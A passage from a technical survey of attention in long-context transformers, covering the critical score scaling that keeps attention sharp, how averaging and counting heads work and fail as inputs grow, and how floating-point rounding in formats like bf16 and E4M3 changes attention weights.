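If β is larger than $\Lambda_n$, replacing $N_n(t)$ with its upper bound $e^{\Lambda_n t}$ gives $Z \le \beta/(\beta-\Lambda_n)$. The top token's weight is therefore at least $1 - \Lambda_n/\beta$. When β is ten times the critical scale, the top token has at least 90% of the weight at any length.

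For the other direction, let Δ be the distance at which $(\log N)/t$ reaches its maximum. By definition, $e^{\Lambda_n\Delta}$ tokens lie within Δ of the top, and each adds at least $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ to Z. The top token's weight is therefore at most $e^{-(\Lambda_n-\beta)\Delta}$. With 1,000 such tokens and $\beta = \Lambda_n/2$, the top token has at most about 3% of the weight.

This second bound is useful only if the group is large. If two tokens are nearly tied and all the others score far below them, a low β gives each of the two about half the weight. So the theorem establishes only that the top two weights become equal when β is far below $\Lambda_n$. For the whole row to become uniform, the group near the top must keep growing with the input.

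An ordinary head has a fixed β of 1, so the theorem becomes a condition on its scores. The head selects its top token sharply while $\Lambda_n$ is well below 1 and starts to lose it as $\Lambda_n$ passes 1. If all competitors have the same gap $g$, then $\Lambda_n = (\log n)/g$, which reaches 1 at $n = e^g$, the same half-weight length as before.

The transition is also gradual in real attention rows. Hayase and Karakida took scores from Qwen-7B-Chat, a 2023 language model from Alibaba, and recalculated the weights with different values of β. The median top weight was 0.15 to 0.20 when β was half the critical scale, 0.40 to 0.45 at the critical scale, and 0.62 to 0.64 at 1.5 times the critical scale.

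### Three ways the scores can be arranged

How fast β must grow to keep attention sharp depends on how $\Lambda_n$ grows with length. The required growth rates for three simple arrangements are given below.

| Scores | Growth of the critical β | Increase from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed | √(log n) | 1.4 times |
| All competitors at a fixed gap | log n | 2 times |
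| Evenly spaced over a fixed range | n | 1,000 times |

**Fixed gap.** The count $N_n(t)$ jumps from 1 to n when t reaches the gap g, so $\Lambda_n$ is (log n)/g. In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyse a layer of this kind, in which every token attends to all the tokens, with a score of 1 for itself and ρ for each other token. Each token is in effect its own target, with a gap of 1 − ρ. They set β = γ log n and find a sharp change at γ = 1/(1 − ρ). For smaller γ, each token attends almost equally to all the others, and without residual connections a single layer pulls all the tokens to the same point. For larger γ, each token attends only to itself and the layer changes nothing. At the threshold, each token gives itself half the weight.

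This layout is very symmetrical and needs at least as many dimensions as tokens, so Chen and colleagues also let the similarities vary within a range. The scale is still log n, but the single threshold becomes an interval. If each token has a group of especially similar tokens, there can be a middle phase in which its attention concentrates on that group. The results also allow a few exact duplicates of each token. The duplicates split the attention but have the same value, so the output doesn't change, much like the repeated B's for the induction head.

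**Normally distributed scores.** Chen and colleagues give a heuristic derivation for independent scores with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of n such scores is about √(2 log n), and neighbouring scores at the top typically differ by about 1/√(2 log n). This difference falls from 0.27 for 1,000 tokens to 0.19 for a million, so β has to grow by a factor of about 1.4 to compensate.

β can grow more slowly here than with a fixed gap, even though the top scores get closer together, because the highest score keeps rising and most other scores fall further below it. With a fixed gap, every new score is the same distance below the highest. A transformer's scores stay within a fixed range, so they cannot keep following a normal distribution as the input grows indefinitely.

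If n scores are spread evenly over a range of width c, neighbouring scores are c/n apart. The critical scale is then about 0.69 n/c, set by the closest competitor. With a range of 10 and a β of 1, the top token has about 1% of the weight at 1,000 tokens. It would have 96% if all its competitors had the lowest score in the range.

The maximum-finding head described earlier is close to this case, because adding items also brings the runner-up closer to the maximum. Its score gap shrinks roughly as 1/n or faster. To keep the same sharpness when going from 16 items to 1,024, the head would have to multiply its scores by about 64, whereas a lookup with a fixed gap would need a factor of only 2.5.

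Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, show how the evenly spaced case can arise from geometry. They fix a query and draw n keys at random from a sphere in d dimensions. The scores are the dot products, so the competition comes from whichever keys happen to land near the query. Softmax mainly counts keys whose scores are within about 1/β of the best possible score, and the expected number of these is proportional to $n\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$. Setting that number to about 1 gives the critical scale

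$$\beta \approx n^{2/(d-1)}$$

If β grows more slowly than this, every weight tends to zero. If it grows faster, the closest key gets all the weight. At the critical scale, a few of the closest keys share most of the weight in random proportions.

In three dimensions the critical β grows like n. This matches the evenly spaced case, because the dot products of a fixed query with random points on an ordinary sphere are uniform between −1 and 1. In five dimensions it grows like √n, as it does in simulations by Bruno and colleagues. In 64 dimensions it grows only like n^0.03, because few random keys land close to the query. The exponent depends on the dimension of the surface that the keys occupy, which may be much lower than the number of entries in each key.

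Their model has no planted target, so it describes a head that picks the nearest of many ordinary candidates. A lookup still follows the log n law if its target's score stays a fixed amount above all the others. Bruno and colleagues take the differences between published laws as evidence that the right scaling depends on the geometry of the competing scores, rather than as a conflict.

### What two trained models prefer

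Existing methods for long inputs fix in advance how attention scores scale with input length n. Hayase and Karakida interpret Scalable-Softmax as multiplying scores by log n, scale-invariant attention by √(log n), and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, by (log n)². They tested which power of log n best suits two trained models and found that it differed between them.

In the first experiment, they ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than the 8,192 tokens it was trained for. They multiplied its attention scores by (log n/log 8,192)^ξ for various exponents ξ and measured how well the model predicted books and mathematical papers. The best exponent was about 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2.0 at 32,768, whereas Qwen's default is 1. The multipliers differ less than the exponents do. At 32,768 tokens, an exponent of 1 multiplies the scores by 1.15 and an exponent of 2 by 1.33.

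The second experiment used GPT-124M, a small model of the GPT-2 type, trained from scratch on contexts of 1,024 tokens. The model had a separate trainable multiplier for each context length. A curve of the form (log n)^ξ fitted the learned multipliers best when ξ was 0.4 to 0.5.

They then estimated how $\Lambda_n$ grew with length in each model, using only the attention scores:

| Model and length | Exponent that worked best or that training produced | Exponent estimated from the scores |
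|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.31 to 2.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.74 to 1.76 |
| GPT-124M, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The two columns come from different data but match on which model needs more than log n and which needs less, so they give the theory decent support. I would not read much into the exact exponents, because log n grows by only about 17% between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, which makes a power of log n hard to tell apart from a small power of n. The Qwen score measurements also come from only nine documents, each GPT-124M configuration was trained only once, and both models are old and small by current standards.

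The same measurements bear on the objection that real competitors might all score far below the target. Hayase and Karakida show one Qwen row, chosen because it lies closest to the average at 32,768 tokens. About four tokens in that row, including the top one, score within 0.33 of the top score, which limits the top token to roughly a third of the weight at Qwen's default scaling. The distance Δ that sets the critical scale also shrank by about 28% to 37% each time the text length quadrupled. These averages cover all the model's heads, including many that may have no single target, so a particular lookup head could do much better.

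Hayase and Karakida take the scores as given and leave deriving $N_n(t)$ from a model's architecture or training as an open problem. A researcher who has measured a head's score gaps on short texts must therefore also assume how many close competitors a longer text will contain to calculate the length at which the head will lose its target.

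## What happens to heads that count or average?

A head that averages over its whole input should give each of n tokens a weight of 1/n. Its weights should therefore fall towards zero as the input grows, although the same fall ruins a lookup. If a fifth of the tokens are commas, and the value is 1 for a comma and 0 for anything else, the head outputs 0.2 whether the input has 100 tokens or a million.

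Slightly unequal scores also have only a small effect on an average. If half the tokens are of interest and score 0.01 higher than the rest, the head outputs 0.5025 instead of 0.5, at any input length. The error becomes a problem when a later layer computes a count from this output, because 0.0025 amounts to a quarter of a token in 100 tokens but 25 tokens in 10,000.

### A proportion is not a count

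An averaging head outputs the proportion k/n, not the count k. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows this by repeating a sequence, which doubles every count but leaves every proportion the same. An attention layer without position codes therefore gives the same output for the original and the repeated sequence. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with neither position codes nor a causal mask cannot tell "10" from "1100". A causal mask helps with some inputs, but not with a string of identical tokens, because each token averages over copies of itself and ends up with the same vector however long the string is.

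A start token solves this problem because every input contains exactly one. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) uses a marker token in this way. The head attends equally to all n tokens, and each value vector has one entry for every property to count and one entry for the marker. If the counts are $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the output is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,(x_1, \dots, x_k, 1)$$

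The marker's entry is 1/n, and dividing any other entry by it gives a count. Often a later layer can skip the division; for example, it can check whether a count x is below 4 by comparing x/n with four times 1/n. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) builds programs from such steps, in which attention layers compute fractions and later layers add, subtract and compare them.

At a fixed length n, this head's output changes by 1/n when the count rises by one. The selective counting head described earlier outputs 1/(1 + w) for w matching tokens, so one more match changes its output by about 1/w². With 10 matches in 10,000 tokens, one more match changes the selective head's output by 0.0076, compared with 0.0001 for this head. If nearly all the tokens match, the selective head's output changes less than this head's.

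Both the start-token reference and selective counting appear in trained models. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports counting heads that use the start token in GPT-2 small, some of them in the first layer. In *Contextual Counting* (2024), a model that learned to count 1s within marked regions has a head that attends only to the relevant 1s and the start token. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) gives a construction with a start token that needs only one hidden neuron to read out the result.

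### Brackets nested at most four deep

A program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a small trained transformer shows how the start token works in practice. The model reads a string of opening brackets (a) and closing brackets (b), nested at most four deep, and lists the symbols that may come next. The program averages uniformly over everything so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token (BOS). It then applies three rules:

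- an opening bracket may follow if #a − #b is below 4 · #BOS;
- a closing bracket may follow if #a is greater than #b;
- the string may end if #a equals #b.

A string with 26 opening and 23 closing brackets has 50 tokens, including the start token. The shares are 0.52 for opening brackets, 0.46 for closing brackets and 0.02 for the start token. The left side of the first rule is 0.06 and the right side is 0.08, so the program allows another opening bracket. If one follows, both sides become 4/51, so the program rejects a fifth level of nesting.

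The decision depends on whether the right side exceeds the left by 1/n or equals it. This margin is 0.02 at 50 tokens and 0.0001 at 10,000. In exact arithmetic, a test that switches at zero is correct at every length. But a trained MLP might switch at 0.01, halfway between the two cases at 50 tokens. It would match the program up to just under 100 tokens, and after that it would wrongly reject the fourth level of nesting.

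Huang and colleagues trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested on lengths from 51 to 150, where the margin is still about 0.007 or more. They inferred the rules from the MLP's responses to a sample of inputs, so they cannot tell exactly where the MLP switches. The model also has a fixed maximum input length, so at 10,000 tokens only the program makes a prediction.

Unequal scores can cause errors at shorter lengths than the shrinking margin does. If opening brackets scored just 0.01 higher than closing ones, the head would overstate the depth by about 0.005n, which is one bracket at 200 tokens and 50 at 10,000. The programs extracted for maximum depths of 2 and 12 do give opening and closing brackets different weights, so later steps have to compensate. Any small error in that compensation would also grow with length.

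### Tasks that depend on proportions

Deciding which of two symbols is in the majority also means comparing two shares, but the margin need not shrink. It depends on how the leading symbol's advantage grows with the input:

| Input | Margin at 100 tokens | Margin at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One symbol leads by a single token | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Fair coin tosses (typical lead) | 0.08 | 0.008 |
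| 60% one symbol, 40% the other | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the score mismatch of 0.01 that made the bracket count wrong would shift the margin by only about 0.005 at any length. Finding the most frequent token in a string works the same way. Huang and colleagues extracted a program that turns the shares directly into output scores, so the token with the largest share gets the highest score without any counting.

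Long majority inputs can be easy or hard, depending on their source, but long bracket strings are always close to a tie because the task limits the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets to four.

### What it takes to read out a count

A bracket program needs to recognise only a few small numbers. Reporting any count up to a maximum L requires more from the readout. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) work out how much more for a very simple model with one head, no MLP and no position codes. The model counts the spaces in a string of spaces and letters, using a boundary token as its reference.

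Let γ be the boundary token's weight relative to one space. If the string consists of k spaces, the head's output lies a fraction k/(k + γ) of the way from the boundary token's vector to the space's vector. Each additional space increases this fraction by less, so a readout that multiplies it by a constant cannot recover k exactly. If γ is very large, though, the fraction is close to k/γ, and the readout can multiply by γ and round.

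In their construction, the largest error is

$$\frac{L^2}{L+\gamma}$$

To keep it below one half, γ has to exceed 2L² − L, which is about 20,000 for counts up to 100 and 2 million for counts up to 1,000. The boundary token's score only has to rise from about 9.9 above a space's to about 14.5. The magnification, however, has to grow a hundredfold, and it comes from the lengths of the model's vectors. Shaffy and colleagues calculate how the longest of these must grow with L. The rates depend on where layer normalisation sits:

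| Layer normalisation | Growth of vector length | Increase from L = 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | L | 10 times |
| Before attention, learned scale and shift | L | 10 times |
| After attention, nothing learned | L^1.5 | 32 times |
| After attention, learned scale and shift | L^0.75 | 5.6 times |
| Before attention, nothing learned | no length is enough beyond a fixed L | – |

The last row fails because normalisation keeps the scores, and therefore γ, within a fixed range. Normalising after attention places the counts along an arc. The start of the arc is nearly straight, so the counts there need less magnification to be readable. Without a learned scale, the readout vector has to supply all the magnification, which is why the third row is worse than the first.

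A classifier with a separate output for every possible count avoids the large vectors, but its margins shrink as L grows. In the classifiers that Shaffy and colleagues trained, the smallest gap between the right count's score and the runner-up's fell from about 10⁻³ at L = 100 to 10⁻⁶ at L = 1,000. Only one of three training runs at L = 1,000 got every input right.

They suggest this could explain some failures on long inputs. Training stops once the vectors are long enough for the training lengths, and no arrangement of vectors of that size allows counting much further. They present this as a hypothesis for larger models, which have MLPs and many layers.

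### Vocabulary size and embedding width

Yehudai and colleagues study counting when there are many kinds of token. Their model must report how often the last token occurs in the sequence. They compare the vocabulary size m with the embedding width d, the number of entries in each token's vector.

If d is at least m, each token can have its own entry. Uniform attention then produces a histogram of the input, and an MLP picks out the entry for the last token. Yehudai and colleagues write this histogram as a sum of token vectors. Softmax gives that sum divided by the input length n, so the MLP also needs n. If m is larger than d, tokens share entries and their counts interfere. Once m reaches 2d, the histogram method has an error of at least order √n on some inputs.

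Their alternative, CountAttend, works with much narrower vectors. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so with c copies each has a weight of 1/c, and an MLP turns 1/c back into c. This method counts by selecting, so dispersion affects it. If matching tokens score g above all the others, the last token's weight is

$$\frac{1}{c + (n-c)e^{-g}}$$

and the model in effect counts $(n-c)e^{-g}$ tokens too many. With 10 copies in 1,000 tokens and a gap of 5, it would report about 17. Keeping the error below one half takes a gap of 7.6 at 1,000 tokens and 14.5 at a million.

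Yehudai and colleagues also prove that the MLP's width must grow in proportion to n to invert 1/c precisely enough. That much width seems unnecessary if the result only has to round to the right whole number. About √(2n) straight-line pieces are then enough (roughly 140 at 10,000 tokens), and an MLP with one hidden layer needs about one neuron per piece.

For deeper transformers, a theorem sets a limit that holds for any counting method. Consider N copies of one token followed by a last token that either matches them or doesn't. The correct counts for the last token differ by about N between the two cases, even if the two kinds of token have nearly identical vectors. The model must therefore be very sensitive to small differences, and more so as N grows. The theorem also shows that a larger vocabulary forces some vectors closer together, but this adds little at realistic widths. With a vocabulary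 of 100,000 tokens and a width of 64, its upper bound on the smallest distance between vectors is about five times the largest possible distance.

Reporting the count of the most frequent token is harder still. A one-layer model can do it only if the product of its width, number of heads and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to the smaller of m and n. The proof uses inputs in which no token occurs more than twice, so the answer depends on whether any token repeats.

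Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with widths of 16, 32 and 64 on sequences of 50 to 200 tokens and vocabularies of 16 to 512. Errors rose steadily with vocabulary size until the models did no better than always guessing the average count, n/m. Wider models handled larger vocabularies before reaching that point, as did models with more layers and heads. The steady decline is better evidence that width matters than that there is an exact threshold at d = m, where the paper describes a sharp transition. Models trained on sequences of 50 tokens also began to fail as soon as the test sequences were longer. Vocabulary size cannot explain this, because it stayed the same in one of the tests.

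### Counting in language models

Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 four tasks: adding up a string of ones, counting ones in a string of ones, counting ones among zeros, and counting a word in a sentence. Errors rose quickly with input length, whether or not the prompt asked the model to work in steps. By far the most common answer was 100, which suggests that the model was estimating and defaulting to a familiar number. Barbero and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the model's internal representations of long repetitive inputs, which become too similar for low-precision arithmetic to distinguish.

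Yehudai and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and required them to answer immediately. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 got much worse as the sequences grew. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic logic data, did far better, but their errors also rose with length.

Newer models handle short lists well. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted lists of up to 20 items with 78% accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion. Longer inputs are still a problem. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact answer. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Across release years, the median rose only 1.6-fold while context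 windows grew about 80-fold. In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, turning it on had a median effect of zero but used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

Shrinking margins alone cannot easily explain a capacity of 50, because neighbouring shares still differ by about 0.02 at that point. They also cannot easily explain why the choice of separator matters so much. One model counted up to 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs, although a head that averaged uniformly would produce the same shares in both cases.

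In six open-weight models, Dai and Fan found that much of the failure occurs after the count has formed. Within each model's capacity, a linear readout from an early layer gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, and a readout from the last layer was less accurate. Beyond that capacity, the early readout rose more slowly with the true count in all six models, while the last-layer readout fell. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also attributes the failure to information that does not reach the output. So even an accurate description of a counting head could lead to a wrong prediction of the model's answer.

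It is also unclear whether these models count with a single head. In three of the six, shifting the count signal at every item's position in the middle layers changed the answer, while editing it at the final token had little effect. This suggests that the count builds up across many positions before the model uses it.

### When longer inputs make a head more predictable

For some averaging heads, a simple description becomes more accurate as the input grows. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) studies a single attention layer whose tokens are drawn independently at random from one distribution. As the number of tokens grows, the output depends less on which tokens were drawn and approaches a value determined by the distribution.

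If the distribution is normal, that value is a simple function of the query. Suppose that each token is a single number x with mean μ and variance σ², its value is x, and its score is cx, where c comes from the query. Softmax weights each token by $e^{cx}$. Multiplying a normal curve by $e^{cx}$ gives another normal curve of the same width, with its centre moved by cσ². The output therefore approaches

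$$\mu + c\sigma^2$$

and doubling c doubles the shift. With vectors instead of single numbers, the output is likewise a linear function of the query, even though softmax itself is not linear. If the mean is zero, the result is the same as for a form of linear attention that weights tokens by their scores and divides by n. (Shaffy and colleagues also analyse linear attention, but without the division, and their version can count exactly at any length.)

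The input has to be longer when the scores vary more. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the sum in softmax's denominator typically varies by about 1.3% between random inputs of 10,000 tokens. At a standard deviation of 2, it varies by about 7%. At 5, a few extreme scores dominate the sum, and it would take about 70 billion tokens just to bring the variation down to 100%. The theorem's error bound likewise shrinks more slowly when the tokens are more widely spread.

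In simulations with normally distributed inputs, the outputs of softmax and linear attention became more similar as the input grew, and their parameters stayed closer together during training. The analysis assumes that tokens are drawn independently, which is not true of real text, and it covers only one layer without positional encodings. Still, it shows why a head with a narrow range of scores can be easier to describe at 100,000 tokens than at 100 if the longer text has the same mix of tokens.

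## What does rounding do to attention over long inputs?

The formulas for attention weights in the previous sections assume exact arithmetic. Rounding can turn small weights into zero, stop a running sum from growing, and give two different counts, or two different inputs, the same representation. The input lengths at which these errors appear depend on the number format and on which numbers a program stores in it.

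### Number formats

A floating-point number combines a sign, a string of significant bits and a power of two. The number of significant bits determines the gap between neighbouring numbers relative to their size, and the number of exponent bits, which store the power of two, determines how large or small a number can be. The 16-bit format bf16 has eight significant bits, so neighbouring numbers are 2 apart between 256 and 512, and 1/512 apart between 0.25 and 0.5.

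The other common 16-bit format, fp16, has more significant bits and fewer exponent bits than bf16. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) explains that fp16's narrow range often turns small gradients into zero during training, which is why many language models use bf16 instead. The table also includes fp32, the usual 32-bit format, and E4M3, a common 8-bit one. Its last two columns assume that results round to the nearest representable number, with ties going to the neighbour whose last bit is zero.

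| Format | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Smallest positive number | 1/n becomes zero at n = | Adding ones stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 24 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 16,777,216 |
| bf16 | 8 | 8 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 256 |
| fp16 | 5 | 11 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 33.6 million | 2,048 |
| E4M3 | 4 | 4 | 0.00195 | 1,024 | 16 |

### Weights, sums and outputs

An attention head that averages n tokens gives each one a weight of 1/n. If a program stores these weights in E4M3, each weight rounds up to 0.00195 at 1,000 tokens, so the weights add up to 1.95 instead of 1. At 1,024 tokens they all round to zero and the head outputs a zero vector. In bf16 the weights round to zero only at about 10⁴⁰ tokens, because bf16 has as many exponent bits as fp32.

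Running sums are inaccurate in bf16 because it has only eight significant bits. A sum of ones stops growing at 256, since 257 needs nine bits, lies halfway between 256 and 258, and rounds back to 256. Suppose a head averages over 1,000 tokens, 200 of them commas, and keeps both the comma count and the total in bf16. It would compute the fraction of commas as 200/256, or 0.78, instead of 0.2.

Even with exact sums, rounding the final output can make neighbouring counts indistinguishable. The shares 300/1,000 and 301/1,000 both become 0.30078125 in bf16. Between one half and one, bf16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so some neighbouring shares round to the same value soon after 256 tokens. In fp16 this starts at around 2,000 tokens, and in fp32 at around 17 million. The selective counting head described earlier, which outputs 1/(1 + w) for w matching tokens, gives the same bf16 output for 189 and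 190 matches, whatever the input length.

How a head encodes a quantity can matter more than the number format. The bracket program in the previous section compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, and its result depends on a margin of 1/n. If the head outputs the two shares separately in bf16, both are close to one half, and rounding error exceeds the margin by the time the input is several hundred tokens long. The head could instead use a value of +1 for opening brackets and −1 for closing ones, which makes its output the depth divided by n. Depths of 3 and 4 then give 3/n and 4/n, which stay distinct in bf16 at any practical length because small numbers have as many significant bits as large ones.

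### What attention kernels compute

Whether these errors occur depends on the kernel, the program that computes attention on a chip. FlashAttention is a widely used family of kernels. As Qiu and Yao describe it, FlashAttention-2 processes each attention row in blocks, as follows:

1. It subtracts the highest score found so far from every score, so the top token's exponential is e⁰ = 1.
2. It multiplies these unnormalised weights by the values and adds the products to a running output.
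3. It keeps a running sum of the unnormalised weights.
4. After the last block, it divides the output by that sum.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, report that FlashAttention-3 uses bf16 for the inputs to matrix products, fp32 for the running sums and row statistics, and bf16 for the saved output.

This design avoids two of the problems above. In uniform attention, every stored weight is 1 rather than 1/n, so the weights don't round to zero at any length, even in an 8-bit format. The fp32 sums would stop growing only after about 17 million ones were added one at a time, and adding whole blocks at a time raises that limit.

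Rounding the output to bf16 still affects counting heads at a few hundred tokens. Some developers partly avoid this. Chen, Dong and colleagues note that the language model Kimi K3 keeps the attention output in fp32 during training. Even then, a later layer that takes bf16 inputs can lose the same small differences. A lookup is much less sensitive to rounding. An error of one part in 256 changes an output of 10 by about 0.04, which does not affect a readout that rounds to the nearest whole number.

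Rounding the unnormalised weights can make an averaging head more exact. A token that scores up to 0.002 below the top has an exponential between 0.998 and 1, which bf16 rounds to 1. Tokens within this range therefore count equally in the output, as the idealised algorithm assumes. The mismatch of 0.01 in the bracket example is too large to be rounded away.

### Different inputs, same representation

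If two inputs produce the same output in one attention head, the model can still distinguish them if another head preserves the difference. Barbero and colleagues study a more serious loss, which they call representational collapse, in the last token's final-layer vector. The model uses only this vector to predict the next token, so if two inputs produce the same vector, the model must make the same prediction for both.

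Their theorem compares an input of n tokens with the same input plus one more copy of its last token. It assumes that all vectors stay within a fixed range and that the influence of position fades to zero with distance. The proof works through the layers:

1. The last token is the same in both inputs, so its two residual streams start out equal.
2. The extra copy's attention weight tends to zero as n grows, because of dispersion.
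3. The weights on the other tokens also become the same. The sum of the absolute differences between them tends to zero.
4. The two attention outputs therefore converge. The MLP is continuous, so its outputs converge too, and the next layer starts from two nearly equal vectors.

With finite precision, the two vectors become equal once the difference between them is too small for the format to represent, although they might never become equal in exact arithmetic. A model then cannot count a long run of identical tokens exactly, however well it has learned to count.

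The assumptions rule out many inputs. If the last tokens differ, the residual stream carries that difference forward and the vectors need not converge. The vectors can also remain different when the inputs differ in many places. Barbero and colleagues give the example of two rows of scores, one repeating 1, 0 and the other 0, 1. The absolute differences between their attention weights add up to 0.92 at every length. The assumption that the effect of position fades to zero is also doubtful for rotary embeddings, since rotating a vector does not cause that fading.

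In one experiment, Gemma 7B was asked to count the ones in pairs of strings that differed by a single extra 1. The final vectors for the two strings came within about machine precision of each other at around 50 digits. When the earlier digits were random, the vectors still grew closer as the strings got longer, but more slowly. In a copying task, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. These results support the theorem's claim that the vectors converge, but they do not show that rounding causes the wrong answers, because the vectors would also converge in exact arithmetic. Running the same model at two precisions would test this more directly.

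Another of their experiments tested a loss of information that the theorem does not cover. When they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. It did much better at giving the first digit of a string that began with a zero. They attribute the difference to the number of routes through the network. An early token can influence the final vector through many intermediate tokens, while the last token's information has only one route, through its own position in every layer. A hint to check carefully helped, as did alternating ones and zeros. Both Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 7B date from 2024, so newer models may fail at different lengths.

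### When rounding makes attention hard

Rounding small weights to zero can prevent dispersion. Suppose every competing token scores 7 below the target. In exact arithmetic, the target's weight falls to one half at about 1,100 tokens. In E4M3, each competitor's unnormalised weight is 0.0009, which rounds to zero. If the kernel uses the rounded weights throughout, the target keeps all the attention at any length.

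With a gap of 6.9, by contrast, each competitor's weight is just over 0.001 and rounds up to 0.00195, so the target loses half its weight at about 510 tokens instead of 990.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, work out when every competitor is rounded to zero in this way. They study a limit transformer, an idealised model with no maximum context length, which multiplies its scores by log N for an input of N tokens. It then subtracts the highest score from each score, takes exponentials, and rounds any that are 2⁻ᵖ or less to zero. Let γ be the smallest non-zero gap between any two scores the head can produce from the same query. In a single layer with a finite vocabulary and repeating position codes, only finitely many scores are possible, so γ is positive.

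A competitor with a gap of g before scaling then has an unnormalised weight of

$$e^{-g\log N} = N^{-g} \le N^{-\gamma}$$

This is at most 2⁻ᵖ, and so rounds to zero, once

$$N \ge 2^{p/\gamma}$$

From that length on, the head computes average-hard attention exactly. Izzo and colleagues use this threshold as one part of a bound on how long training inputs must be.

Without the factor of log N, the competitor's weight is e⁻ᵍ at every length. It rounds to zero if

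$$g \ge p\log 2$$

and N no longer appears. A competitor is then either absent at every length or present at every length. If it is present, adding more like it causes dispersion as usual.

| Format | p | Hard from N =, if γ = 0.5 | If γ = 1 | If γ = 2 | Gap that vanishes without scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4M3 | 10 | 1 million | 1,024 | 32 | 6.9 |
| fp16 | 25 | 10¹⁵ | 34 million | 5,800 | 17.3 |
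| bf16 | 134 | 5 × 10⁸⁰ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 92.9 |
| fp32 | 150 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 4 × 10²² | 104 |

In a floating-point format, p depends mainly on the exponent range, not the number of bits. Setting p to 16 for a 16-bit format would give a threshold of 65,536 tokens at γ = 1, which is far too low for either fp16 or bf16.

Attention can change abruptly at the threshold. With E4M3 and scaled scores, if every competitor is 0.5 below the target, the target has less than a thousandth of the weight just short of 1,048,576 tokens. At 1,048,576 tokens, the competitors all round to zero and the target has all the weight.

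Rounding small attention weights to zero is unlikely to prevent dispersion in a bf16 model. The widest score spread that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma was about 33, and a competitor's weight rounds to zero only at a spread of 93. In fp16, some competitors' weights could round to zero in the heads with the widest spreads. In E4M3, this could happen in heads with somewhat above-average spreads, though an 8-bit kernel can multiply its weights by a constant before rounding them, which raises the spread required.

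The result also depends on whether the row sum is computed before or after rounding. If a kernel adds up the weights in fp32 before rounding them, a competitor's weight can round to zero in the numerator but still count in the denominator. For example, if the target has a value of 10 and 1,097 competitors each have a value of 4 and a gap of 7, the exact output is 7. Using E4M3 weights in both the numerator and the denominator gives 10, as hard attention would. Rounding only the weights in the numerator gives 5, which is further from the target's value than the exact output, so rounding does not undo dispersion in this case.

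### Fixed precision in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, prove that if attention weights are floating-point numbers with p bits in total, at most $2^{2^p}$ of them can be non-zero. The smallest positive number in such a format is at least $2^{1-2^p}$, so any weight below half of that, $2^{-2^p}$, rounds to zero. Since the weights sum to one, no more than $2^{2^p}$ of them can be that large. On inputs longer than $2^{2^p}$, uniform weights all round to zero. This limit is enormous, but it matters in theoretical work, which often considers what a transformer can compute on inputs of unlimited length.

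The result resolves an apparent contradiction. Earlier work had proved that transformers with fixed precision cannot recognise strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, yet trained transformers learn an even harder version of this task. The impossibility proof applies only beyond the length at which uniform weights vanish. For practical formats, Merrill and Sabharwal put that length at 2¹³⁴ tokens for bf16, 2²⁶ for fp16 and about 2,048 for an 8-bit format, all within a factor of two of the first table. (They print the bf16 figure as about 10⁴², but 2¹³⁴ is about 10⁴⁰.)

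They infer that 8-bit language models will generalise poorly to longer inputs. That is plausible for a kernel that stores normalised weights, but a kernel that divides at the end, as FlashAttention does, avoids this limit. For theoretical work, they let precision grow with log n, which allows uniform attention at every length. They prove that any such transformer can be described in logic with a majority quantifier, which can express that at least half the positions have some property.

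Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study what transformers can still compute when precision is fixed. They define the maximum attention span as the largest number of tokens that can have non-zero weight. Despite this limit, a transformer can check whether a symbol has occurred before by using two layers. A single head seems unable to do this, because if the symbol occurs too many times, the weights on all its occurrences round to zero. The example below uses a span of one token to check at each position whether a 1 has occurred earlier.

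| Step | Position 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer attends to earlier 1s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
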